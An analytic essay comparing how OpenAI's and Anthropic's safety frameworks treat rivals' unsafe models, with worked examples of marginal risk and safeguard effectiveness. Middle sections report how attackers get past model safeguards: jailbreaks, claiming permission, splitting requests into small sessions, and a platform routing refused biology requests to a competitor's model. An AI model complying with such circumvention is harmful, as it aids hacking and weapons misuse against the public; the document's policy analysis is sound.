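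Anthropic hoped that other companies would adopt its approach and compete to solve safety problems. A promise that lapses when rivals ignore the standard does less to encourage this, because rivals know they can release the careful company from the standard by ignoring it themselves. The public also cannot tell what protection such a promise offers without predicting what every other developer will do.

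A defender of conditional promises could answer that unconditional ones give rivals even less reason to cooperate, because rivals benefit from the careful company's restraint whatever they do. If the company will loosen its filters whenever a rival does, the rival cannot win customers for long by loosening first. This is a real incentive, but the retaliation harms other people. In the invented example, it raises the expected successes from 2.8 to 3.0 a year, and hardly any of the added harm falls on the rival. The threat also won't sway a rival that never had safeguards and doesn't want to add them.

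Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024 and dropped the general commitment to pause in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) said the second change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic judges its own safety arguments and can rewrite the policy at any time. He also regretted the loss of the preparations for a pause, because he feared that a company that hasn't kept the ability to stop will never seriously consider stopping.

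People who worked on the policy reply that a voluntary pause was never one of its main aims. They had hoped company policies would lead to regulation, and early proposals for such policies suggested an escape clause in case less careful developers rushed ahead. This explains why they were willing to change the policy but does not help people who read the 2023 text as a promise.

The change also exposes a weakness in the case for holding firm. The 2023 commitment made no exception for ordinary competition, but Anthropic abandoned it once its leaders thought keeping it would be unwise. The company's board could always amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies. An unconditional promise is more dependable than a conditional one only if the company cannot easily withdraw it. thezvi wants Anthropic to say clearly which commitments it cannot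 change at will, and to require a slower, well-defined procedure for changing them.

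## Policies that adjust only under stated conditions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked for a middle course between ignoring what rivals do and matching it. They state in advance what would have to happen elsewhere before they change their own conduct, and what they would then owe the public. OpenAI's clause limits when it may lower its safeguards. Anthropic once had a similar clause, but its current policy mainly covers when it must delay.

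### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

The "Marginal risk" clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies when a rival develops or releases a system at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Such a system could make severe harm much more likely whatever OpenAI does, and reduce how much harm OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires, but only in the same field. For example, a rival's hacking model without comparable safeguards would not justify loosening OpenAI's filters on biology.

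OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, by establishing both that the rival's system has the dangerous ability and that the rival's safeguards fall short. The framework explains in detail how OpenAI tests its own models, but it contains no procedure for testing someone else's. OpenAI's announcement of the framework mentioned only systems that a rival releases, but the clause also covers systems that a rival has developed and not released. An unreleased model is a poor reason to relax a filter, because outsiders have no access to it and so can't misuse it.

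Next, OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The test measures marginal risk against a baseline in which the rival's model is available and OpenAI's still has its full safeguards.

In the invented example, dropping every safeguard on M would raise the expected number of successful attacks by about 7 per cent, from 2.8 to 3.0 a year. OpenAI gives no figure for "meaningfully", so someone could call 7 per cent negligible, even though each attack might kill thousands of people.

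OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The clause sets no deadline for doing so and does not require OpenAI to publish the risk assessment behind its decision.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. It says this is to avoid a race to the bottom. The requirement constrains OpenAI if the rival has decent filters. But if the rival has published its weights and users have stripped out the refusals, almost any filter is more protective, and only the judgement about overall risk could prevent a large reduction in OpenAI's safeguards.

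Rivals' models also count in a less conspicuous part of the framework. Before OpenAI deploys a model at the High level, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. One factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which the committee assesses by reviewing rivals' models past the same threshold and any public evidence of their safeguards. None of the clause's conditions applies to this judgement. The wording would let the committee accept a weaker filter because a rival has none, though OpenAI may not intend this. OpenAI would not have to announce the decision, because its written requirements would not have changed.

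OpenAI had expected to update the April 2025 text before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced a rewrite in August, after finding that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity and after another unreleased model had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI thinks the old framework no longer fits the systems it is building. These reasons concern OpenAI's own models, so it is not yet clear whether the new version will keep the clause on rivals.

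### From a footnote to two sets of standards

Anthropic's earlier clause was looser. It was in the policy that took effect in March 2025, in a footnote to the sentence on how the company can amend the policy. It applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic said it might then lower the safeguards it required, reasoning that it would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

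This footnote did not require Anthropic to confirm anything rigorously or to stay more careful than the rival. A forecast that the rival would soon cross the threshold was enough. Anthropic assumed that its added risk would be small, whereas OpenAI has to assess this each time. But OpenAI's clause does not require it to argue for regulation. In the invented example, regulation could reduce the 2.8 successes that come from the rival's model, while filters on M cannot.

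Anthropic replaced this arrangement in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. It cited a collective action problem, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones continue. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. The current version, 3.4, no longer contains the footnote.

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists its own plans next to the stricter standard it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone.

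For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's plans and the industry-wide standard are nearly the same, because Anthropic expects its existing protections to meet both. They differ more for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. Meeting the industry-wide standard would take a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the second-highest of RAND's five levels.

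The gap between Anthropic's own plans and the industry-wide standard is widest for models that automate AI research. Anthropic plans ambitious security research and wants to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble. The standard would also require a developer to show that no insider, including its chief executive, could use the models to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic says it can't guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

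Some of Anthropic's own plans are also not promises. Many come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company describes the roadmap's goals as public targets for grading its progress, not hard commitments.

### When Anthropic must delay

Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic makes binding commitments that take its rivals into account. Most of the appendix concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If progress normally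 multiplies "effective compute" by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
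| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection against a major risk, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

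Under the table, Anthropic has no duty to delay if a rival has, or will soon have, a highly capable model that the rival cannot show is safe. One such rival is enough, because Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors applies only if all competitors are careful. This follows from Anthropic's argument against halting unilaterally, but it gives the least careful company a great deal of influence over what the policy requires.

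The two companies also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI's clause doesn't permit it to relax anything if it can't tell whether a rival has crossed a threshold, while Anthropic's appendix doesn't require it to delay if it can't tell whether it is ahead or whether its rivals are careful. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has "clear evidence" of a lead, but ends as soon as it stops believing that the lead is significant. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

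This became a practical matter in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Anthropic may therefore be close to having a highly capable model, but its lead would require it to delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. In October, Meta had released two models that its chief executive placed at the frontier. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

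A few weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, which suggests that Appendix A did not require them.

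Anthropic clarified in April that it may pause whenever it sees fit, so the appendix sets only a minimum. The minimum still matters because Anthropic can end a voluntary pause as freely as it began one. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4, from July, as current, so Anthropic had not yet written the pause into the policy.

### When the decision rests on marginal risk

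Anthropic has a separate procedure for when it wants to proceed because rivals already pose much of the danger. The procedure is part of the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. For each danger, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision.

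The report must contain more if Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and if it justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk. In that case, it has to cover four further subjects:

- how its current and future models and their safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
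- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or building more capable ones, including benefits for safety research and policy
- what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation

The benefits analysis is especially useful because a low marginal risk means only that going ahead adds little harm, which could be true of a model that benefits no one. The account of advocacy continues the duty from the 2025 footnote, although Anthropic now has to report its efforts and no longer promises a significant investment.

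If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, both the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This gives the Trust a veto that it doesn't have over an ordinary Risk Report. However, the Board can amend the policy after only consulting the Trust, so the policy itself doesn't stop the Board from removing the veto.

Anthropic's published reports have relied on arguments about absolute risk, at least for misalignment, the danger that a model acts on harmful aims of its own. The August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's precautions would probably limit catastrophic harm. A rival's release wouldn't make any of these claims more likely to be true. The first report, from February, described the company's existing protections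 by AI Safety Level, an older scale of safeguards that also does not depend on rivals.

Biological risk is a harder case for this procedure, because in February Anthropic could not make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. The extra requirements begin only when Anthropic determines that the industry-wide risk is high. If Anthropic could not tell, it would not have to meet them, even if rivals' models had influenced its decision.

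No developer appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, whose clause requires a public acknowledgement. OpenAI responded to Astra by tightening its controls. Anthropic presented its February rewrite as preparation for a situation that had not yet arisen, so it did not claim to be using the footnote. A critic could reply that the rewrite went further than using the footnote would have, because it ended a general commitment to pause, while the footnote only allowed Anthropic to lower particular safeguards.

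Informal use would be harder to detect, because OpenAI's committee and Google's reviewers can both consider rivals' models in an ordinary release decision without having to announce it.

### One model under both policies

Suppose M can help science graduates make a known weapon, and its strict filter stops all misuse. In April, a rival releases the model that gets 28 per cent of graduates through the task, with no safeguards. The company now considers a looser filter, which would annoy fewer biologists but let half of the ten groups of attackers use M. Those five groups would succeed 30 per cent of the time, and the other five would use the rival's model. The expected number of successes would then be

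5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.28 = 2.9

a year, compared with 2.8 under the strict filter.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the company loosen the filter? | Yes, if it judges that the extra 0.1 is not a meaningful increase | Yes, because its own added risk is small | No, it plans to keep protections at least as strong |
| What must it establish about the rival? | That the rival has crossed the threshold without comparable safeguards | That the rival has crossed or soon will, without equivalent protections, and seriously endangers the world | Nothing, because the plan has no exception for rivals |
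| Must it stay more careful than the rival? | Yes | No such condition | The question doesn't arise |
| What does it owe the public? | An acknowledgement, and information showing that it is still more protective | An acknowledgement of the overall risk, and efforts to obtain regulation | A report of any noteworthy change in its protections |

Under the current policies, OpenAI could loosen the filter, but Anthropic would have to depart from its stated plan to do so. Anthropic could still change the plan. If its practice departs from what a Risk Report describes, it commits to reporting noteworthy changes and trying hard to keep lasting ones from significantly increasing the risk.

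The result is different if the dangerous ability is AI research. Suppose the company is developing a model that makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 and keeps up that pace for months. The company doesn't yet know how to make the model safe, and a careless rival is about to finish a similar one. The model would reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, and OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would have no duty to delay under Appendix A, because it would have neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors. If it determined that the industry-wide risk was high and went ahead mainly because of the rival, it would need approval from the Board and the Trust.

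OpenAI could argue that the competitor clause also allows it to relax the halt, because the clause covers Critical systems and OpenAI lists the halt among its safeguard guidelines. It would still have to judge that continuing did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Undefined terms and interested judges

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as the company published it. One weakness is that "meaningfully" and "comparable" are undefined, and most cases depend on them. In the example, two honest people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether an extra 0.1 successes a year is meaningful.

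Anthropic's policy has similar gaps. For example, it doesn't say what counts as a "significant lead" or a "strong argument". Anthropic replies that it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It used to list specific controls for future models and found this too rigid. It concedes that, without such lists, developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is.

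The threshold for automated research shows why Anthropic wants this flexibility and why critics might distrust it. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold concerned the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that a constant pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Both revisions addressed real ambiguities, but they also affected when the commitments in Appendix A begin, and Anthropic decided on the revisions itself.

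Companies could reduce the vagueness without claiming more precision than they have. OpenAI, for example, could promise to publish its estimate of the added risk whenever it used the clause. Readers could then judge whether the increase was meaningful.

A harder problem to fix is that each company has an interest in the question it judges. OpenAI would decide whether a rival's safeguards were worse than its own, and finding that they were could save it money and please its customers. Its framework provides for outside evaluators and independent experts, but largely at OpenAI's discretion.

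Anthropic has done more to address this. An outside reviewer cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The Trust can also request a review, and at least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. But Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. Otherwise, it could make a marginal-risk argument about biological weapons without an outside review, unless the Trust requested one.

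METR recently tested how well outside review works, with access to extensive private data from Anthropic. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress, just short of doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

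The review usefully put a disagreement on the public record, but readers can't easily settle it for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Appendix A depends on claims about who is ahead, which the same secrecy would make hard to check.

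The research organisation GovAI worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, argues that the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones, although readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself. This fairly describes the 2025 footnote but is a less convincing defence of the 2023 policy, whose only exception was for an extreme emergency.

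## Whether safeguards still prevent misuse when an unguarded equivalent exists

OpenAI's test for lowering a safeguard because of a rival depends on how much harm the safeguard still prevents when people can use the rival's model instead. Critics who call such a safeguard pointless assume it prevents almost none. A short calculation shows when that assumption would be right for deliberate misuse. The calculation does not cover accidents or loss of control, which can happen without anyone choosing a dangerous model.

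### Calculating prevented misuse

Suppose N people a year try to cause some particular harm with a company's model, and the safeguards stop a share s of them. Without safeguards, the model would raise each person's chance of success by u1. Of the people whom the safeguards stop, a share q switch to the rival's model, which raises their chance by u2. The others carry on without AI. The safeguards then prevent

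N × s × (u1 − q × u2)

successes a year. The table uses invented numbers: 100 attempts, safeguards that stop 90 per cent of them, and an uplift of one percentage point from the company's own model (N = 100, s = 0.9, u1 = 0.01).

| Rival's uplift (u2) | Share who switch (q) | Successes prevented a year |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | – | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| 0.006 | 0.95 | 0.387 |
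| 0.012 | 0.95 | −0.126 |

If 95 per cent of blocked users switch to an equally good model, the safeguards prevent only 0.045 successes, a twentieth of what they would prevent with no rival, and the critics are nearly right. But if the rival's uplift is 0.006 instead of 0.01, the safeguards prevent more than eight times as many successes at the same rate of switching. If everyone switched, the safeguards would still prevent 0.36 successes. So a modest gap in capability can matter more than how easily people switch.

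In the last row, the safeguards do harm because the people they block switch to a better tool. This could happen only if the company's own model were less capable than the unguarded one.

When an attack has many steps, a small difference in a model's reliability can produce a gap as large as the one between an uplift of 0.006 and one of 0.01. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent a step, it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time.

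The earlier estimate that M's safeguards prevented 0.2 successes a year assumes that every blocked group switched to the rival. M gave 26 points of uplift over the internet and the rival gave 24, so the estimate is 10 × (0.26 − 0.24). By the same formula, the safeguards would prevent 1.4 successes a year if only half the groups switched and the rest relied on the internet.

A safeguard that anyone can talk their way past has a low s and prevents little misuse, whether or not a rival exists. The remedy is a better safeguard. Estimates of q should cover only the people whom the safeguards stop. Someone skilled enough to get around a filter can probably also find and run another model. The people a filter stops are more likely to be novices, who may switch less often than attackers in general.

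### Finding another model, switching to it and combining the two

Lowering safeguards to match an equally capable rival's leaves misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The first two determine q. The formula doesn't account for combined use because it assumes that each attacker uses one model.

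People who spend time on hacking forums can easily learn that uncensored models exist. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, describes Luciferus, a subscription service that the security company Sophos found could generate malware. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums by searching for the names of uncensored models, and found that 62.5 per cent promoted applications built on such models. In the rest, skilled users shared instructions for running the models locally.

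It is harder to know which of these models are any good. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) gathered 97,895 AI-related threads started on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and read more than 3,000 closely. Forum users often discussed "Dark AI" services, which sellers advertise as chatbots without guardrails, but the researchers saw no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with them. People who said they had built one such service admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

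Buyers can also be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. In a market like this, some attackers will keep using a famous model that refuses them because they have never heard of a better one. Williams and colleagues worry that lowering the famous model's safeguards would help these attackers.

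Switching to an open model costs little money but often means accepting a worse model. According to Hughes and colleagues, from late 2024 forum users found it harder to trick the main chatbots into ignoring their safeguards, and the jailbreaks that did work often lasted only days. Discussion moved to open models that run offline, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. But these models were slower, needed more computing power and were generally of far lower quality.

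Two security companies report similar trade-offs. ReliaQuest (2026) found that criminals' preference had shifted towards uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. These are less capable than the best closed models, but they behave more predictably and do not cut users off mid-task. ThreatDown (2026) counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as free of guardrails, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. But it also found that criminals increasingly relied on rented access to legitimate frontier models. Both companies sell protection against cyberattacks, and an unknown number of the downloads were by researchers and hobbyists.

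None of these studies measured q, but they suggest that many blocked criminals switch to a weaker tool. That is closer to the 0.387 row of the table than to the 0.045 row.

Attackers also combine models, a risk Williams and colleagues raise, citing Jones and others (2024). Anthropic found an example in a fraud run by a Chinese app studio with more than 20 dating apps. Claude wrote the messages for over 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for hired workers to send, and an image model made the profile pictures.

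Suppose that two unguarded models together give an uplift of 0.013, while each alone gives 0.01. If attackers would use both whenever they could, and 95 per cent of blocked users switch, the safeguards prevent

90 × (0.013 − 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.315

successes instead of 0.045. However, combined use can also weaken a safeguard. An attacker can take the refused questions to the rival's model and keep using the guarded one for the innocent parts of the work. That attacker has more than the rival's 0.01 to work with, so the safeguards prevent less than 0.315.

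### Hacking and fraud

Cybercrime involves many attackers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which includes only those it caught on its own service. With so many attempts, tiny differences add up. At 10,000 attempts a year instead of the table's 100, the 0.045 would become 4.5. But most single attacks do far less damage than a biological weapon could.

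It is unclear how many of these attempts safeguards stop. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that researchers at the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines. The logs came from applications such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the attackers got models to comply, usually just by saying they had permission. One abandoned a model with safeguards and finished the task with an uncensored version. In another case, a model objected to an attacker who was flooding websites with traffic, but by then the attacker already had the tools.

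This is direct evidence of what attackers do, but it probably makes safeguards look weaker than they are, because someone who gave up after a few refusals would leave little in the logs. Biasini also reports only one switch to an uncensored model, and doesn't say how many other attackers met refusals or what they did next.

Anthropic's experience with one Iranian attacker shows that the share can vary. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker split the work into smaller sessions. A safeguard could therefore have an s of 0.9 against crude requests and a much lower one against an attacker who splits up the work. With the weaker rival and 95 per cent switching, a fall in s from 0.9 to 0.2 would reduce the number of successes prevented from 0.387 to 0.086, even though the rival had not changed.

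Hughes and colleagues are more positive about safeguards, concluding that guardrails make it harder for novices to use AI for crime at scale. In an update covering forum posts up to July 2026, they found that Claude had become widely popular for coding on the forums, while jailbreaks had become more elaborate. They also suggest that changes in the prices of illicit services over time could indicate how well safeguards are working. In 2023, for example, someone on a forum was charging a dollar for a fake nude image of any woman. Few people would pay for such images if anyone could make them easily with a mainstream model.

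Some criminals go to considerable trouble to reach guarded models, which suggests that the free alternatives are worse. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at the owner's expense. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. Stolen keys also provide free computing and make the activity look like the owner's, but those advantages do not explain why someone would pursue an unreleased model in particular.

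For routine attacks, though, open models may already match guarded ones. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses an attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The attacker gave Claude vague instructions and let it find weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. The article argues that Qwen 3.6, running on the attacker's own computer, could now automate the work just as well. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), researchers see open-weight models approaching the leading companies' models in cyber capability, which gives attackers more options outside monitored services.

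Novices may not need AI at all, since Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled criminals got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation. For them u1 is close to zero, and a filter prevents little even if no rival model exists. Anthropic, however, says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its evidence comes from cases it selected as its most notable, while Hughes and colleagues sampled ordinary forum discussion and could easily have missed successful criminals who keep quiet.

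There is a good case for relaxing safeguards on routine help that open models already give, such as adapting a known attack. Filtering these requests prevents little crime and hinders people who test and repair systems. Checking who is asking helps only up to a point, because the same person can report security flaws and exploit them. One extortionist claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies they had also broken into and extorted.

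The argument that attackers can just switch to an unguarded model is much weaker for abilities that only the newest models have. Anthropic found a group of Chinese-speaking operators who had Claude search for unknown flaws in network equipment around the clock. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. If weaker models can't do this, a blocked attacker loses the ability until those models catch up. Even a few months' delay helps if defenders use the same ability to find and fix the flaws first.

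### Biological weapons

Few people try to make biological weapons, but one success could kill thousands. Suppose there were 100 attempts a year and each success killed 10,000 people. A safeguard that prevented an average of 0.045 successes a year would save an average of 450 lives a year. With only one attempt a year, the same safeguard would still save an average of 4.5. A safeguard can therefore be worth a considerable expense even if it prevents very few successes.

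Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that information may not be enough for an attack without a laboratory and dangerous materials. These obstacles reduce the uplift from every model. If they halved both u1 and u2, the safeguards would prevent half as many successful attacks, but still the same proportion of those that the unguarded model would add. The difficulty of laboratory work is therefore a reason to expect fewer attacks, but it doesn't show that a rival's model has made the safeguards pointless.

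Two studies from February 2026 came to very different conclusions about how much models help novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting all the help they could have.

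*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The researchers registered their statistical plan before they knew which participants had used a model. The few earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer or had lasted only a short time.

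The laboratory trial is closer to what a weapon-maker would have to do, and it suggests that success on computer-based tasks overstates how much models help in practice. The trial does not rule out a small effect, and current models are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

Both studies compared AI with the internet, so they help to estimate u1 but not how much a safeguard prevents once a rival model exists. A trial could test this more directly by giving one group an unguarded model, and another group a guarded model and permission to use any other model they could find. The difference in their results would show how much the safeguard still prevented when people could switch models or combine them.

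Zhang's study also raises doubts about s. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm. But much of this information also has legitimate uses, so the result may be weak evidence of how the strictest filters handle an explicit request for help with a weapon.

Some evidence suggests that an open model can already give similar advice. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. All three gave accurate guidance, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is open-weight. On this task, a filter on one of the closed models could have withheld little that Llama would not provide. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to biological weapons, and think that safety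 assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from words. But they did not test whether a novice could carry out the instructions, and Hong and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about that.

Evidence about how people respond to blocked biology requests comes mostly from Anthropic's cases. In a 30-day sweep of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The people in its published cases are working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, so terrorists might behave differently.

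In one case, switching required no effort from users. A filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists and evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. The platform's developer had added a feature that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. For these requests, q could be close to 1, even if a scientist had never heard of the other model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

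The formula leaves out how safeguards can help detect misuse. In the same case, the blocked request alerted Anthropic to the platform, and the company shared its findings with other AI companies and governments. If Anthropic had dropped the filter because a more permissive model existed, it might never have investigated.

In another case, a researcher planning work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models restricted the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic says gave limited, mostly clerical help. The researcher evidently still found a weak Claude model worth using, but Anthropic could not see whether they also used other companies' models. The case is therefore only weak evidence that the filters prevented the researcher from getting stronger help.

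Filters did much less in Anthropic's other three cases, because the company had designed them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, and the filters did little to impede two projects on toxins. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably distinguish a drug developer from a weapon-maker in such technical work, and that the safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

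The case for relaxing safeguards against known biological weapons would be much stronger if an open model gave novices the same practical help. The evidence does not yet show that one does, because a model that gives equally good advice in conversation may not help novices succeed equally often in a laboratory. For new weapons, the case depends on what help experts can get elsewhere, which neither uplift study measured. A strict filter may also burden legitimate users less in biology than in cybersecurity, because relatively few people need the most dangerous laboratory methods and a developer can verify many of those people through their institutions.

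## Whether risks add up when many developers cross the same threshold

A company's filter prevents little misuse if the people it blocks can switch to an equally capable model without one. This reasoning applies only when an attacker chooses the model. Nobody sets out to get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot or to lose control of an AI system, so a rival's unsafe model can add to these harms without reducing those from the company's own model. The combined risk from all developers and models may therefore keep rising as more developers cross a threshold, even if the later models give attackers nothing new.

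### Accidents grow with the number of users

Chatbots can trigger delusions, assist suicide attempts or give harmful health advice without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues expect such accidents to increase with the number of people exposed.

Suppose a chatbot without safeguards seriously harms 2 in every million users each year, and one with safeguards harms 0.2. A rival with 100 million users and no safeguards harms 200 people a year. A company with 50 million users harms 10 if it keeps its safeguards and 100 if it drops them. Dropping them adds 90 victims a year, whether or not the rival exists.

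Strict safeguards might drive some users to the rival, which would weaken the case for them, but they would still reduce the harm to those who stay. If 5 million of the company's users left, the rival would harm 10 of them, and the company would harm 9 of the 45 million who stayed, for a total of 19 victims rather than 100.

The number of people exposed matters more here than the number of developers. Ten unguarded chatbots with 10 million users each would harm about as many people as one with 100 million. Another developer's unguarded chatbot therefore adds almost no harm if it only attracts users from other unguarded chatbots, but it adds a good deal if it attracts people who used guarded chatbots or had never used a chatbot.

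Williams and colleagues think structural risks might also grow with each careless deployment. These are harms that come from how AI changes institutions and incentives, and they are much harder to express as a rate per user.

### A separate chance of losing control at each developer

For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and point out that two such models could double the probability. More exactly, if n developers each carry an independent chance p, the chance of at least one disaster is

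1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each developer independently carries a 1 per cent risk, the combined risk is 1.99 per cent for two developers, 4.9 per cent for five and 9.6 per cent for ten. The tenth developer adds about 0.91 percentage points to the total, only slightly less than the 1 point it would add if it were the only developer.

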